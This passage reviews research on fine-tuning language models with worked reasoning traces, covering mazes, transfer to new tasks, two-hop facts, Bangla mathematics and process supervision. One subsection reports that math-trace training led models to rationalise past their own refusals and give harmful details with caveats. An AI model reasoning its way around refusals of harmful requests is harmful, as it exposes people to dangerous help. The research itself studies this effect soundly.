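The maze models were trained from scratch on mazes alone, so "close" and "create" were arbitrary symbols to them, and only the training data connected a trace with a path. A pretrained model has already been trained on vast numbers of explanations in which the steps lead to the conclusion. The experiment shows that a network can benefit from traces without using their meaning, but it doesn't show that a pretrained model does the same.

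Valmeekam and colleagues therefore also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a pretrained model with 8 billion parameters, on 50,000 Wilson mazes. They wrote the A\* traces as English sentences. The table gives the percentage of mazes the model solved.

| Training | Wilson | Kruskal | Depth-first | Drunkard | Cave-style |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 14.5 | 0.2 |
| Solutions only | 99.7 | 98.5 | 78.2 | 61.5 | 0.2 |
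| Correct traces | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.3 | 53.4 | 6.0 |
| Swapped traces | 98.0 | 98.2 | 76.6 | 38.1 | 0.7 |

The paper describes the results as largely consistent with those of the small models, and cites the large gain from swapped traces over the untrained model. But training on solutions alone gave the same gain or more on every kind of maze except the cave-style ones, where both scores were below 1%. So there is no sign that adding swapped traces to the solutions helps, and on Drunkard mazes it lowered the score considerably. Correct traces raised the score on depth-first mazes by 21 points, and all of those solutions had valid traces, so the content of the traces mattered there. On Drunkard mazes, even correct traces did worse than solutions alone.

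Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that Qwen may have already learned to solve mazes and needed only to learn the answer format. That would explain the 99.7%, but it would also make Wilson mazes a poor test of what traces add for this model.

In a companion study, *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) fine-tuned pretrained models to answer questions about a passage. A correct trace names the type of question and then quotes the fact that answers it. For example, if a question asks where else somebody worked while employed at a certain university, the trace should give the type as "during" and quote the job whose dates overlap. The incorrect traces name the wrong type and quote the wrong fact, but the correct answer still follows. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on questions about overlapping events (CoTemp), real search queries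 (MARCO) and short artificial stories (bAbI).

| Dataset | Model | Answers only | Correct traces | Incorrect traces |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CoTemp | Qwen3-1.7B | 60.3 | 52.9 | 63.9 |
| CoTemp | Llama-3.2-1B | 44.7 | 39.6 | 45.6 |
| CoTemp | Llama-3.1-8B | 82.9 | 82.0 | 79.3 |
| MARCO | Qwen3-1.7B | 3.4 | 26.3 | 20.3 |
| MARCO | Llama-3.2-1B | 33.4 | 33.7 | 28.9 |
| bAbI | Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9 | 94.4 | 95.2 |
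| bAbI | Llama-3.2-1B | 96.5 | 94.4 | 86.2 |

Training on incorrect traces gave better results than training on correct ones in three of the seven comparisons, and one of those differences is three questions out of 376. Training on either kind of trace was mostly no better than training on answers alone. The one large gain was Qwen's on MARCO, where incorrect traces gave about three quarters of the improvement that correct ones did. But Qwen scored 3.4% after training on answers alone, which is strangely low beside Llama's 33.4%, so the traces may have fixed some problem particular to that run.

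Bhambri and colleagues suggest that the models learned the structure of the traces and ignored their meaning. This may be partly true, but the models did not fully learn to write incorrect traces. On CoTemp, those trained to quote the wrong fact still scored 57% and 74% for quoting the right one. Their traces therefore still had some relation to the question, unlike swapped maze traces.

In the same study, Bhambri and colleagues tested whether traces that help a model also make sense to people. They fine-tuned models on traces from DeepSeek R1, a much larger reasoning model, and these gave the highest accuracy on CoTemp for every model but one. They then showed each kind of trace to 25 people. When asked whether the reasoning helped them understand the model's conclusion, readers gave the R1 traces 3.31 out of 5 and the short, correct two-step traces 4.86. Readers also found the R1 traces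 about twice as mentally demanding. A developer who picks training traces by how clear they look could end up with a less accurate model, at least on this task. The R1 traces were also longer and came from a stronger model, so the study does not show that they were useful because they were hard to read.

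## Worked solutions and transfer to new kinds of problem

Developers who fine-tune a model on worked solutions usually hope it will also improve on problems unlike those in the training set. The maze results give reason to doubt this, since traces from the wrong maze helped small models as much as correct traces did. In *Beyond In-Distribution Success*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested transfer on what they call compound tasks, in which each step uses the results of some earlier steps and the input determines which ones.

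### A compound task by hand

One task is to find the length of the longest increasing subsequence in a list of numbers. A subsequence may skip numbers but not reorder them. In the list 48, 49, 26, 47, 50, the longest has three numbers, for example 48, 49, 50.

The trace goes through the list once. For each number, it finds the longest subsequence so far that ends in a smaller number, and adds one to its length. The first four rows below follow an example from the paper, and the fifth extends it.

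| Number | Number it follows | Longest subsequence ending here | Best so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 48 | none | 1 | 1 |
| 49 | 48 | 2 | 2 |
| 26 | none | 1 | 2 |
| 47 | 26 | 2 | 2 |
| 50 | 49 | 3 | 3 |

Wang and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on lists of 4 and 16 numbers and tested them on lists of 10. In a second task, the model counts the ways to reach the end of a row in steps of one, two or three when some positions are forbidden. They trained it on rows of 20 and 40 positions and tested it on rows of 30. For a third task, they fine-tuned Phi-3.5-mini, a small pretrained model, to recover linear equations from data and apply them. For example, given that y is 6 when x is 1 and 12 when x is 3, it should find y = 3x + 3 and predict 18 when x is 5. They tested it on two versions of new problems, with numbers of variables and equations different from those in training.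 The table gives percentage accuracy.

| Task | Answers only, familiar | Answers only, new | Traces, familiar | Traces, new |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Longest subsequence | 97 | 14 | 99.5 | 75 |
| Counting paths | 83 | 21 | 100 | 81 |
| Equations, version 1 | 39 | 2 | 100 | 95.9 |
| Equations, version 2 | 49 | 12.6 | 95 | 90.5 |

Even when trained on 10 million examples of the subsequence and path tasks, the answer-only models got only about 30% right on the new length, though they were nearly perfect on the lengths they had trained on. The models trained with traces were also graded more strictly, because their intermediate values had to be right as well as their answers.

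The new lengths are partly familiar to a model trained on traces, because the trace for a list of 16 numbers begins with a complete trace for its first 10. The model has therefore practised everything that a list of 10 requires except stopping there. A model trained only on answers is never shown the answer for those first 10 numbers. A length of 10 also lies between the two training lengths, so the experiment doesn't test whether the model could handle a list of 30.

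Wang and colleagues prove a theorem about this overlap, in which traces narrow the gap between training and test data in proportion to the share of test traces that already appear as the opening of some training trace. But by their formula this share is tiny, because 50 possible numbers give about 10¹⁷ lists of length 10, and 10 million examples cover almost none of them. The models must have learned the step itself and reused it on new lists, which the theorem doesn't explain.

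### Missing steps

Wang and colleagues also varied how detailed the traces were by keeping each step with a probability of 30%, 50%, 70% or 100%. Traces that kept 70% or all of the steps transferred best. With between 1,000 and 10,000 training examples, complete traces gave 55% to 75% accuracy on new lengths, while sparser ones stayed below 40%.

"Granularity" is a slightly misleading name for this, because randomly thinning a trace leaves gaps in it. If the row for 49 is missing from the table above, the row for 50 depends on a value that appears nowhere in the text. The experiment shows that such gaps are harmful, but a trace with fewer, larger steps and no gaps might work well.

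In the equation task, models also did worse when the trace did not repeat the relevant facts just before each step. Accuracy on new problems fell from 94.7% to 12.6% in the first version and from 95.2% to 55.8% in the second. Accuracy on the training problems also fell, to 43.6% and 63.8%. These models had trouble learning the task at all, so their lower accuracy on new problems is not specifically a failure of transfer.

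### Combining two facts

Many questions require a model to combine facts it learned separately. To answer "What is the capital of the country where OpenAI is based?", it has to combine the fact that OpenAI is based in the United States with the fact that the capital of the United States is Washington, D.C. In *Compositional Generalization from Learned Skills via CoT Training*, Yao, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied such two-hop questions in an invented world of 2,000 entities and 200 relations.

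Researchers trained an eight-layer transformer on all the single facts and on many two-hop questions, but left 5% of the facts out of the two-hop questions. The out-of-distribution test asks two-hop questions about pairs of these facts, so the model has been trained on both facts but never on combining them. The trace for such a question is a single token, the entity that links the two facts.

The answer-only model learned to answer new questions about the ordinary facts only long after it had memorised the training questions. Even after millions of training steps, it showed no sign of combining the held-back facts. The model trained on traces was nearly perfect on new questions about the ordinary facts after about 4,000 steps. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reports, in a comparison with its own method, that trace training reaches nearly 100% on the held-back facts.

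Yao and colleagues examined the network's activations with two techniques. The logit lens converts the activations of a middle layer into token probabilities, as if that layer were the last. Causal tracing replaces an activation with one from a different question to see whether the output changes. They found that the model works in two stages. In the first, the lower layers retrieve the middle entity, and the upper layers carry it unchanged to the output. After the model writes this entity down, the second stage starts from it in the lowest layers, without using the original entity or the first relation.

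For ordinary facts, the middle entity became readable at layer 3 in the model trained on traces and at layer 5 in the one trained on answers. Yao and colleagues suggest that finding it earlier leaves more layers for the second hop. Writing the entity out probably matters more, because the model can then use all its layers for the second hop. An answer-only model has to look up the second fact in its upper layers, and it was never trained to retrieve the held-back facts there. *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* (2025) supports this explanation. In its experiments without traces, the model could use a fact learned from one-hop questions in a given hop only if the fact had also appeared in that position in a two-hop question. With traces, transfer was better but inconsistent, possibly because the model had to write tokens in positions where it had never seen them.

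In the first version of Yao and colleagues' *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Explicit CoT Training* (2025), a model trained on one-hop and two-hop questions could not answer three-hop questions unless the researchers split each one into two overlapping two-hop questions or added some three-hop examples to the training set. The model could apply a pattern it knew to new facts, but it did not extend the pattern on its own. This fits poorly with the paper's later claim that traces teach a model "how to think".

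Errors in the traces also reduced transfer. The next table gives a two-layer model's accuracy on the held-back facts when some two-hop training examples contained random wrong entities.

| Share of faulty examples | Only the final entity wrong | Both entities wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 97.8% | 53.7% |
| 20% | 77.6% | 8.4% |
| 40% | 49.1% | 0.3% |

This doesn't contradict the maze results, because these examples also train the model towards a wrong answer. But a wrong middle entity adds to the damage, because the second hop starts from it.

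The evidence from real questions is more limited. Yao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama2-7B on 6,442 two-hop questions with both answers written out, then tested it on 2,320 questions where it had known both facts but failed to combine them. The loss on the test questions fell during training, but that doesn't show how many the model now answered correctly.

### From mathematics to other subjects

*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines whether training a model on worked solutions in mathematics helps it with coding, science and other tasks. The paper responds to an influential claim by Chu and colleagues that models memorise under supervised fine-tuning but generalise under reinforcement learning.

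Ren and colleagues used base models, which are pretrained but not trained to follow instructions. The main ones were Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters and InternLM2.5 with 20 billion. The standard training set has 20,480 mathematics problems with responses from a larger model, Qwen3-32B. Each response consists of a long exploratory trace, with false starts and checks, followed by a short, tidy solution. They kept only responses with the right final answer and did not check the individual steps.

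Ren and colleagues trained for eight passes through the data and found that performance outside mathematics typically dipped, recovered, and ended above the starting level. The dip was often deeper and the recovery slower than in mathematics. After one pass, the 14-billion-parameter model was much better at mathematics, but it had gained little in coding and science and had become worse at following instructions. An experiment that stopped there would have supported Chu and colleagues.

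Response length followed the opposite course, rising sharply at first and then falling, and the longest responses tended to coincide with the weakest results. Early in training, the models often wrote long responses that repeatedly explored unproductive paths. Later they were right more often and used fewer words. The model seems to learn what a long trace looks like before it learns how to use one. If so, early checkpoints are a poor guide to the final result.

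Repetition was important for the recovery. In one comparison, two models trained for the same number of steps with the same batch size, one on 2,500 problems repeated eight times and the other on 20,000 problems seen once. The first scored 59.9% on graduate-level science questions, against 46.8% for the second, and 61.7% on competition mathematics, against 48.0%. Eight passes over all 20,000 problems raised the scores to 63.3% and 66.0%, but took eight times as much computation. Clear overfitting appeared only when Ren and colleagues doubled the learning rate, kept it constant and trained for 16 passes.

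The dip also appeared in other model families, and when models trained on code instead of mathematics. Gemma3-27B, one of the additional models, improved late in training but less steadily.

### Which solutions transferred

Ren and colleagues then compared four training sets of about 20,000 examples. The short solutions keep only the tidy endings of the standard solutions, without the exploratory traces. The human solutions, from the NuminaMath collection, answer the same mathematics problems but vary in quality and often skip steps. The last set contains long traces for Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. For example, a player can use 3, 5 and 8 to reach 16 as (5 − 3) × 8. The table gives the percentage scores of the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model.

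| Training data | Competition mathematics | Coding | Graduate science | Following instructions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 14.7 | 37.5 | 44.1 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, long traces | 66.0 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 68.9 |
| Mathematics, short solutions | 17.0 | 40.3 | 48.3 | 71.7 |
| Mathematics, human solutions | 14.0 | 20.4 | 38.4 | 52.8 |
| Countdown, long traces | 41.7 | 43.8 | 53.0 | 61.3 |

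Long traces improved reasoning by far the most, while short solutions were slightly better for following instructions. The human solutions made performance worse almost everywhere. InternLM also did much better with Qwen's short solutions than with the human ones, which suggests that the Qwen students' results weren't simply due to text by another Qwen model being easier for them to learn from.

The Countdown result is the most surprising because the game requires no algebra, science or programming, yet training on it nearly tripled the score in competition mathematics. Ren and colleagues conclude that the model learned general procedures such as backtracking and checking. It may also have learned when to use procedures it already had from pretraining. InternLM's results are consistent with either explanation. Countdown training can teach a model how to search, but not mathematics it doesn't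 know. On a standard mathematics test, it raised InternLM's score only from 53.7% to 54.5%, while long mathematics traces raised it to 80.3%.

Because this table has no row for training on answers alone, comparing long and short solutions shows only what the exploratory part adds to a solution that already has steps. The models trained on long traces also write far longer responses, so part of their advantage is extra computation at test time.

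The base model's ability mattered as much as the data. Ren and colleagues trained Qwen3 models of four sizes on the same long traces. The largest improved broadly, while the 8- and 4-billion-parameter models recovered from the dip but gained less. The 1.7-billion-parameter model gained almost nothing or got worse on every test, even in mathematics. Its responses also stayed long, which suggests that it learned only to imitate the look of a trace.

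Fine-tuning did better than reinforcement learning on all five reasoning tests when both methods were trained on the same problems for the same number of updates. This is reasonable evidence against the claim that only reinforcement learning generalises. It doesn't show that fine-tuning is better in general, because the two methods used different amounts of computation and reinforcement learning depends heavily on how the reward is set up.

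### A cost in safety

Training on the same mathematics traces made the models more willing to help with harmful requests. Ren and colleagues gave the models 300 such requests and used GPT-4.1 to judge the responses. The share of fully harmful responses rose substantially in all three main models after training on long traces, but much less after training on short solutions to the same problems, so the mathematics itself can't be the main cause.

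Before training, the base models often refused in a sentence or two. Afterwards, they started with a warning, reasoned that the request might be for educational purposes, and then provided the harmful details with caveats. Ren and colleagues suggest that the models had learned to persist until they found a way around an obstacle, and that they now treated their own refusals as obstacles.

To measure this, they counted responses with more than two typical phrases of self-justification. The share was 6.3% for the 14-billion-parameter base model, 31.0% after training on the short solutions and 67.3% after training on the long traces. During training on long traces, the share closely tracked the rate of harmful responses (a correlation of 0.98). The count may partly reflect length, since a longer trace has more room for such phrases, and this weakens the evidence. The finding that harmful responses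 increased doesn't depend on the count. However, these are base models, and a model with thorough safety training might react differently.

### An answer-only control in Bangla

Ali and Hossain (2026), in *MathShikkha*, provide the control that Ren and colleagues lack. They fine-tuned four models with 4 to 7 billion parameters on 1,030 mathematics problems in Bangla. The training target was the answer alone in one condition and a Bangla worked solution by GPT-5.4, followed by the answer, in the other. The problems, training method and scoring were the same in both conditions.

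They tested the models on 291 held-out problems from the same collection and on 432 problems from a separate set based on Bangladeshi school textbooks. They searched for overlap with the training problems and found none. The table gives percentage accuracy.

| Model | Same collection: answers only | Same collection: traces | Textbook: before training | Textbook: answers only | Textbook: traces |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
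| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.5 | 47.4 | 68.8 | 46.5 | 66.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 47.1 | 44.0 | 58.6 | 37.7 | 65.8 |
| Mathstral-7B | 48.8 | 43.6 | 25.7 | 26.2 | 49.8 |
| GanitLLM-4B | 29.6 | 48.1 | 67.2 | 45.1 | 72.1 |

On the familiar kind of problem, only GanitLLM did better when trained on traces rather than answers. The other three models did slightly worse with traces, but the differences were not statistically significant. When Ali and Hossain retrained Qwen with a different random seed, however, it scored 11 points lower with traces than with answers, which was a significant difference. On the textbook problems, all four models scored 20 to 28 points higher with traces.

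Most of that advantage arises because answer-only training made the models worse. Three of them lost about 21 or 22 points on the textbook problems when trained only on answers, whereas training on traces roughly preserved or improved their performance. Only Mathstral, which started far behind, made a large gain over its untrained version.

The simplest explanation is that answer-only training teaches a model to stop writing steps. Models trained this way wrote between 7 and 26 tokens per problem on average, compared with more than 370 for those trained on traces. The results by difficulty fit this explanation. Before training, Qwen solved about two thirds of the textbook problems, whether they took one step or three. After answer-only training, it solved 56.6% of the one-step problems and 25.7% of the three-step ones. After trace training, it solved 72.4% and 62.4%. The answer-only model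 may still have been able to solve longer problems but not used that ability. Prompting the answer-only models to write out their steps would show how much ability they actually lost.

Answers alone may have been enough on the familiar problems partly because either kind of training can teach the model how this collection writes its answers. The scoring compares answers as text after removing superficial differences, so learning that style may account for some of the improvement. Before training, Qwen scored only 37.1% on these problems, although it could solve 68.8% of the textbook problems.

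Training on the traces did not make the reasoning more valid either. Human raters scored the logic of the steps at 1.00 out of 2 for untrained models and 0.94 for trained ones, which is not a significant difference. Two of the raters were also authors, though an outside expert settled their disagreements. In 15.4% of the rated responses, a right answer followed from invalid reasoning. Half the responses in the sample had the right answer, so about 31% of the right answers followed from invalid reasoning. Training did change the language the models wrote in, from almost entirely English to Bangla about 92% of the time.

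### Counting the parameters a solution style needs

Prasad, Joshi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* that good traces make a task easier to fit because each step from question to answer is simple, even though a long trace makes the target far longer than a bare answer. They measure this by intrinsic dimension, the smallest number of adjustable parameters with which a model can learn the task to a given standard.

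Their measurements use LoRA, a method that freezes a model's weights and trains a small correction to them. A 1,000 × 1,000 weight matrix has a million entries. LoRA adds to it the product of a 1,000 × r matrix and an r × 1,000 matrix, so when r = 1, only 2,000 numbers need training. The researchers can set the number of trainable parameters by changing r and choosing which matrices to correct.

They prepared solutions in 14 styles for the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, a standard dataset. For each style, they trained Gemma-3 4B with 30 different numbers of trainable parameters and recorded the smallest number at which its accuracy on the training problems reached a threshold. This threshold, the same for every style, was 90% of the best accuracy that any style reached after one pass through the training data at full capacity. To measure generalisation, they trained at full capacity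 and averaged the accuracy on GSM8K's test problems and five harder or altered sets, which change the wording or the numbers or add irrelevant sentences. The table shows some of the styles.

| Style of solution | Parameters needed (millions) | Average test accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answer only | 5,246 | 7.2 |
| Filler text, then answer | 2,730 | 8.2 |
| Bare equations | 533 | 22.1 |
| One or two sentences | 3.9 | 32.6 |
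| The same, with 8 unrelated steps | 1,969 | 11.7 |
| Free-form trace by Gemma 27B | 2.05 | 42.0 |
| Program that a computer runs | 1.49 | 46.2 |

(The first figure exceeds the model's own 4 billion parameters because LoRA at full size trains two matrices for each original one.)

Styles that needed fewer parameters generalised better. The rank correlation across the 14 styles was 0.93 for this model and 0.75 for a version with 1 billion parameters. The next best predictor was how probable the solution text was under the untrained model, with correlations of 0.82 and 0.63. Solution length was a weak predictor, with correlations of 0.31 and 0.24. Other reasonable thresholds gave similar results.

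Much of the 0.93 correlation comes from the difference between poor styles and good ones. Among the eight styles with an average accuracy above 30%, the correlation calculated from the paper's figures is about 0.66. The measure is therefore better at identifying bad styles than at choosing between good ones. It also requires dozens of training runs per style, and a developer could test the trained models directly with less compute.

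This explanation is plausible but partly circular. A model that can't work out an answer in one go can reach the threshold only by memorising the training answers, which takes many parameters and doesn't help with new problems. A good trace removes the need to memorise. But the measure then shows only that the trace made the problems easier to solve, not which feature of the trace did so.

In experiments where half the one- or two-sentence solutions led to a wrong answer, the number of parameters needed rose from 3.9 million to 2,730 million, and average accuracy fell from 32.6% to 20.6%. Faulty solutions follow no common rule, so the model has to learn them one by one.

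Traces did not lower the intrinsic dimension on every task. Prasad and colleagues also tested four of the styles on puzzles such as rotating a coloured cube, continuing a number sequence and counting rectangles. On these puzzles, training on answers alone needed the fewest parameters (0.40 million) and gave the highest accuracy (49.8%), while free-form traces needed 3.92 million and gave 38.8%. On algorithmic tasks such as converting numbers between bases, the order was reversed, with an accuracy of 7.7% for answers alone and 73.2% for programs.

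### When transfer appeared

In the synthetic tasks, training on traces helped with new problems when they needed steps the model had practised, in a pattern it knew. This was true of lists of 10 numbers and new pairs of facts, but not of questions with a third hop. Transfer from Countdown to competition mathematics looks much broader, but the Qwen models had already learned most of the mathematics they needed in pretraining, and the same traces did little for InternLM.

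For pretrained models, the solutions also had to be mostly correct, and the problems had to be easier to solve in steps. In Ren and colleagues' experiments, transfer required a large enough model and several passes over the same traces. Finding no transfer after one pass with a small model is therefore weak evidence about how the traces would affect a larger one. Broad transfer can also be undesirable, since the training that improved coding and science also weakened refusals.

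In all these comparisons, the models trained on traces also wrote out their steps during the test, unlike the small models that learned rationales as a second output. The comparisons therefore don't show how much of the advantage would remain if the models had to answer without writing out steps.

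## Right answers with wrong steps in school mathematics

In the Bangla study, nearly a third of the right answers came from invalid reasoning. The models had learned by copying worked solutions, and their training never penalised bad steps that they produced themselves. A developer who wants sound steps can use process supervision, which scores each step, instead of outcome supervision, which scores only the final answer.

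### How a model learns to score steps

The scores usually come from a reward model, a second language model that reads an attempt and estimates how likely it is to be right. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues trained two kinds, both of which give a probability after every step. The outcome-supervised model learns to predict whether the attempt will end in the right answer. The process-supervised model learns to predict whether every step so far is right, using labels from people who marked the first major mistake in each attempt.

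Suppose an attempt at the bakery problem reads "4 + 6 = 24 rolls baked. 24 − 9 = 15 rolls left." Outcome supervision counts both steps as correct because the final answer, 15, is right, while process supervision counts both as incorrect because the mistake comes in the first.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) scores a whole attempt by multiplying the probabilities that each step is correct. A sound attempt whose two steps score 0.98 and 0.95 gets 0.93, while a faulty one whose steps score 0.10 and 0.20 gets 0.02. A developer can generate many attempts and keep the highest-scoring one without changing the model, or train the model by using the scores as rewards in reinforcement learning.

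### Similar accuracy, different steps

Uesato and colleagues fine-tuned a language model with 70 billion parameters on GSM8K problems. In their most outcome-based method, the model attempted each problem 96 times and they trained it on the attempts with the right answer, repeating this for several rounds. In the process-based method, they trained it on human-written solutions. At test time they again generated 96 attempts and chose one, either by majority vote or with a reward model. People then checked the steps in 200 correctly answered problems per model. The table gives percentages.

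| Fine-tuned on | Attempt chosen by | Wrong answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Own attempts with the right answer | Majority vote | 23.5 | 19.8 |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3 | 11.4 |
| Own attempts with the right answer | Outcome-supervised reward model | 16.6 | 12.4 |
| Human solutions | Outcome-supervised reward model | 14.8 | 4.4 |
| Human solutions | Process-supervised reward model | 14.1 | 3.5 |

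In one problem, the outcome-trained model had to work out how many face masks a man uses in two days. It correctly found that he uses six a day, then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied by 2 and got the right answer, 12.

The figures for wrong steps are noisy because the raters often disagreed. The 19.8% would fall to 7.9% if both raters had to find a mistake and rise to 31.7% if one was enough. The two ways of fine-tuning differ in their training text as well as in what was scored, since one model was trained on its own text and the other on human text. Only the reward model changes between the last two rows, and their results differ by less than one percentage point.

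This is probably because the outcome-supervised reward model had in effect learned to check steps. It was trained on answer labels, but its predictions agreed with them only 77% of the time, compared with 85% for the human step labels. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a bad step is easier than working out the answer. When they used this reward model's scores in reinforcement learning, instead of only checking answers, the share of right answers with a wrong step fell from 12.4% to 5.5%.

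*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a model that predicts outcomes accurately must pick up information about the steps if the steps largely determine the outcome and nothing else reveals it. School mathematics comes close to meeting these conditions because a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer, but tasks with easily guessed answers do not.

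Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI collected about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions, whereas the earlier study had about 10,000 on 1,560. They used MATH, a harder set of problems, and tested each reward model by having it choose among attempts at each problem. The process-supervised model chose a right answer for 78.2% of the problems. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, it scored 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for the outcome-supervised model and 61.3% for majority voting.

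These two reward models had different training sets, so Lightman and colleagues also ran a smaller comparison in which every reward model learned from the same attempts. Their large process-supervised model labelled the steps. Training on step labels worked better than training on answer labels at every dataset size. Some of the difference came from right answers with wrong steps. Labelling an attempt correct only if all its steps passed worked better than checking its answer, but not as well as labelling each step.

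The two studies are compatible because they used very different amounts of step supervision. In Lightman and colleagues' smaller comparison, a few step labels gave about the same accuracy as many answer labels, which is roughly the comparison Uesato and colleagues had made. The advantage of step supervision may also be larger on hard problems, because when most attempts contain an error, it helps little to learn that an attempt failed and more to learn where it first went wrong. However, step supervision also did better on the easiest MATH problems, so difficulty cannot be the whole explanation.

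The theorem in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) is consistent with both results. The paper attributes any observed advantage of process supervision to limitations of current algorithms, not to a basic lack of information in the outcomes.

OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) presented process supervision as also having a safety benefit, because it directly trains a model to produce reasoning that people endorse. This is a reasonable hope, but the experiments did not test it. Lightman and colleagues never trained the model that wrote the solutions on the step scores, and they reported only whether the chosen answers were right.

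Step labels can now come from sources other than people. *LeanPRM* (2026) trains a model to check written proofs. The training labels are based on Lean, a language in which a computer can verify each step of a proof.

### School problems that a program can check

Puduppully and colleagues avoided human raters by using iGSM, a generator of artificial school problems. Ye and colleagues had designed iGSM and taken their models' success on longer problems as evidence that the models had learned to reason. All arithmetic in iGSM is modulo 23, so 21 + 18 gives 16, the remainder when 39 is divided by 23.

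In one problem, each manatee in a salt marsh has 18 ilea (a part of the intestine). The marsh has 3 more manatees than that, and each manatee has as many salivary glands as the marsh has manatees. How many organs does the marsh have?

| Quantity | Calculation |
| --- | --- |
| Ilea in each manatee | 18 |
| Manatees in the marsh | 3 + 18 = 21 |
| Salivary glands in each manatee | 21 |
| Organs in each manatee | 21 + 18 = 16 |
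| Organs in the marsh | 21 × 16 = 14 |

Suppose a trace gets the fourth line by adding the number of manatees, instead of the number of glands, to the number of ilea. The sum is still 21 + 18 = 16, and the answer is still 14. The checking program rejects this trace because the step uses the wrong quantity, although someone who checked only the arithmetic would find nothing wrong.

Puduppully and colleagues trained transformers with 124 million parameters from scratch on problems of up to 15 operations, changing only the traces. None of the models learned from step scores. The table gives the percentage of right answers.

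| Traces in training | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Valid, only the necessary steps | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
| Valid, every quantity in the problem | 98.9 | 86.5 | 75.3 | 68.7 |
| First 10% of sentences shuffled | 99.9 | 98.5 | 83.9 | 60.1 |
| First 30% of sentences shuffled | 98.6 | 74.9 | 43.5 | 27.8 |
| Swapped with another problem's | 81.7 | 19.9 | 16.5 | 17.4 |
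| None | 87.6 | 24.7 | 18.0 | 17.7 |

Always answering 0 would score about 15%, so the last two models had learned almost nothing that worked on the longer problems. The model trained on swapped traces wrote nearly the same lines about canned peas and canned broth before answering a question about a shark's bones and another about the animals in a newt enclosure. It got both right, but both problems were very short. Swapped traces had worked much better for mazes. Puduppully and colleagues suggest this is because the new mazes differed only in layout, while longer school problems require more calculations in sequence.

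The models trained on shuffled traces never wrote a valid trace either, but they did use the text they wrote. One solution began with a jumble of symbols that included the values 13 and 22, which the model then used correctly in the readable steps that followed. A trace can therefore help with a calculation even when part of it is unreadable.

### How often right answers follow invalid steps

The model trained only on valid, necessary steps still wrote invalid ones on longer problems. Among its right answers, 0.5% had invalid traces on problems with 15 operations, 7.5% on those with 20 and 31.6% on those with 23. For just over half of the right answers with invalid traces at 23 operations, the mistake can be found only by comparing the trace with the problem.

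One problem sets the number of document boxes in a backpack equal to the number of classrooms at a school, which is 0. The model instead copied 17 from its previous step. It then skipped the quantity that depended on the document boxes and used another backpack's contents in its place. There were no backpacks of the first kind, so the model multiplied the result by 0 and still got the right final answer.

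The increase to 31.6% came from a rise in invalid traces, from 20% of problems to 58%. The paper's counts imply that about a third of invalid traces led to the right answer at every length from 20 to 23 operations, so the increase does not show that the model relied less on its trace for longer problems.

The arithmetic also makes it unusually easy to reach the right answer despite a mistake. At 23 operations, 377 right answers followed a trace whose first fault was a step with the wrong inputs. In 234 of them, the faulty step happened to use or produce the right value, and in 119 a later multiplication by zero removed the error. Such coincidences are less likely in ordinary school problems. The models may also have been weaker than the training recipe allows. Ye and colleagues reported 76.8% right answers with valid traces at 23 operations, while Puduppully and colleagues got only 39.7%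 with the same recipe. The study is strong evidence that valid training traces don't guarantee valid output, but the 31.6% figure may not apply elsewhere.

Puduppully and colleagues also tested whether the model selected the steps it needed or always calculated through to the last quantity, by keeping each problem's text but asking about a different quantity. At 20 operations, the share of correct solutions that included unnecessary steps rose from 0.4% to 3.7%, or from 1.3% to 9.6% when the problems contained more irrelevant facts. Nearly all the extra steps led towards the original question's answer. The model had therefore learned a fixed routine from the training questions to some extent, but over 90% of its correct solutions still had no unnecessary steps.

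### Do models learn answers before steps?

Some invalid traces might be a sign of unfinished training. Pengmei, Mavromatis and colleagues (2025) tracked answers and traces throughout training in *The Kinetics of Reasoning*. Their small transformers learned facts about invented entities, then answered questions such as which of three people is tallest. The trace for that question listed the three heights before the answer. The models had seen individual facts about the entities in the test questions, but had never trained on questions of this kind about them.

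Traces raised accuracy at sorting three entities from 18% to 92%. They didn't help the model find the one entity that met several conditions. With two conditions, 93% of the intermediate steps were right but only 1% of the answers were.

On the comparison and sorting tasks, the share of responses with a right answer rose faster than the share with both a right answer and a right trace. The gap eventually closed, but on harder problems it was larger and closed later. Pengmei and colleagues conclude that the model finds a shortcut to the answer before it learns to follow the steps, and they call this a phase of unfaithfulness.

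At least part of the gap has a simpler explanation. If the heights are 65, 72 and 68 and the trace gives the first as 64, the second person is still the tallest, so the answer is right but the full response counts as wrong. In the sorting task, a partly correct answer also earned partial credit, while the full response had to be completely correct. The accuracy of the intermediate steps rose faster than that of the answers. The model may therefore have learned most individual steps first, then the answers, and finally how to write a whole trace without a mistake.

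Longer training also improved the traces, but mainly near the lengths the model had practised. When Puduppully and colleagues doubled the number of training steps, the share of right answers with invalid traces fell from 7.5% to about 4% on problems with 20 operations, but only from 31.6% to about 29% on problems with 23. Each figure comes from a single run, so the smaller change may be noise.

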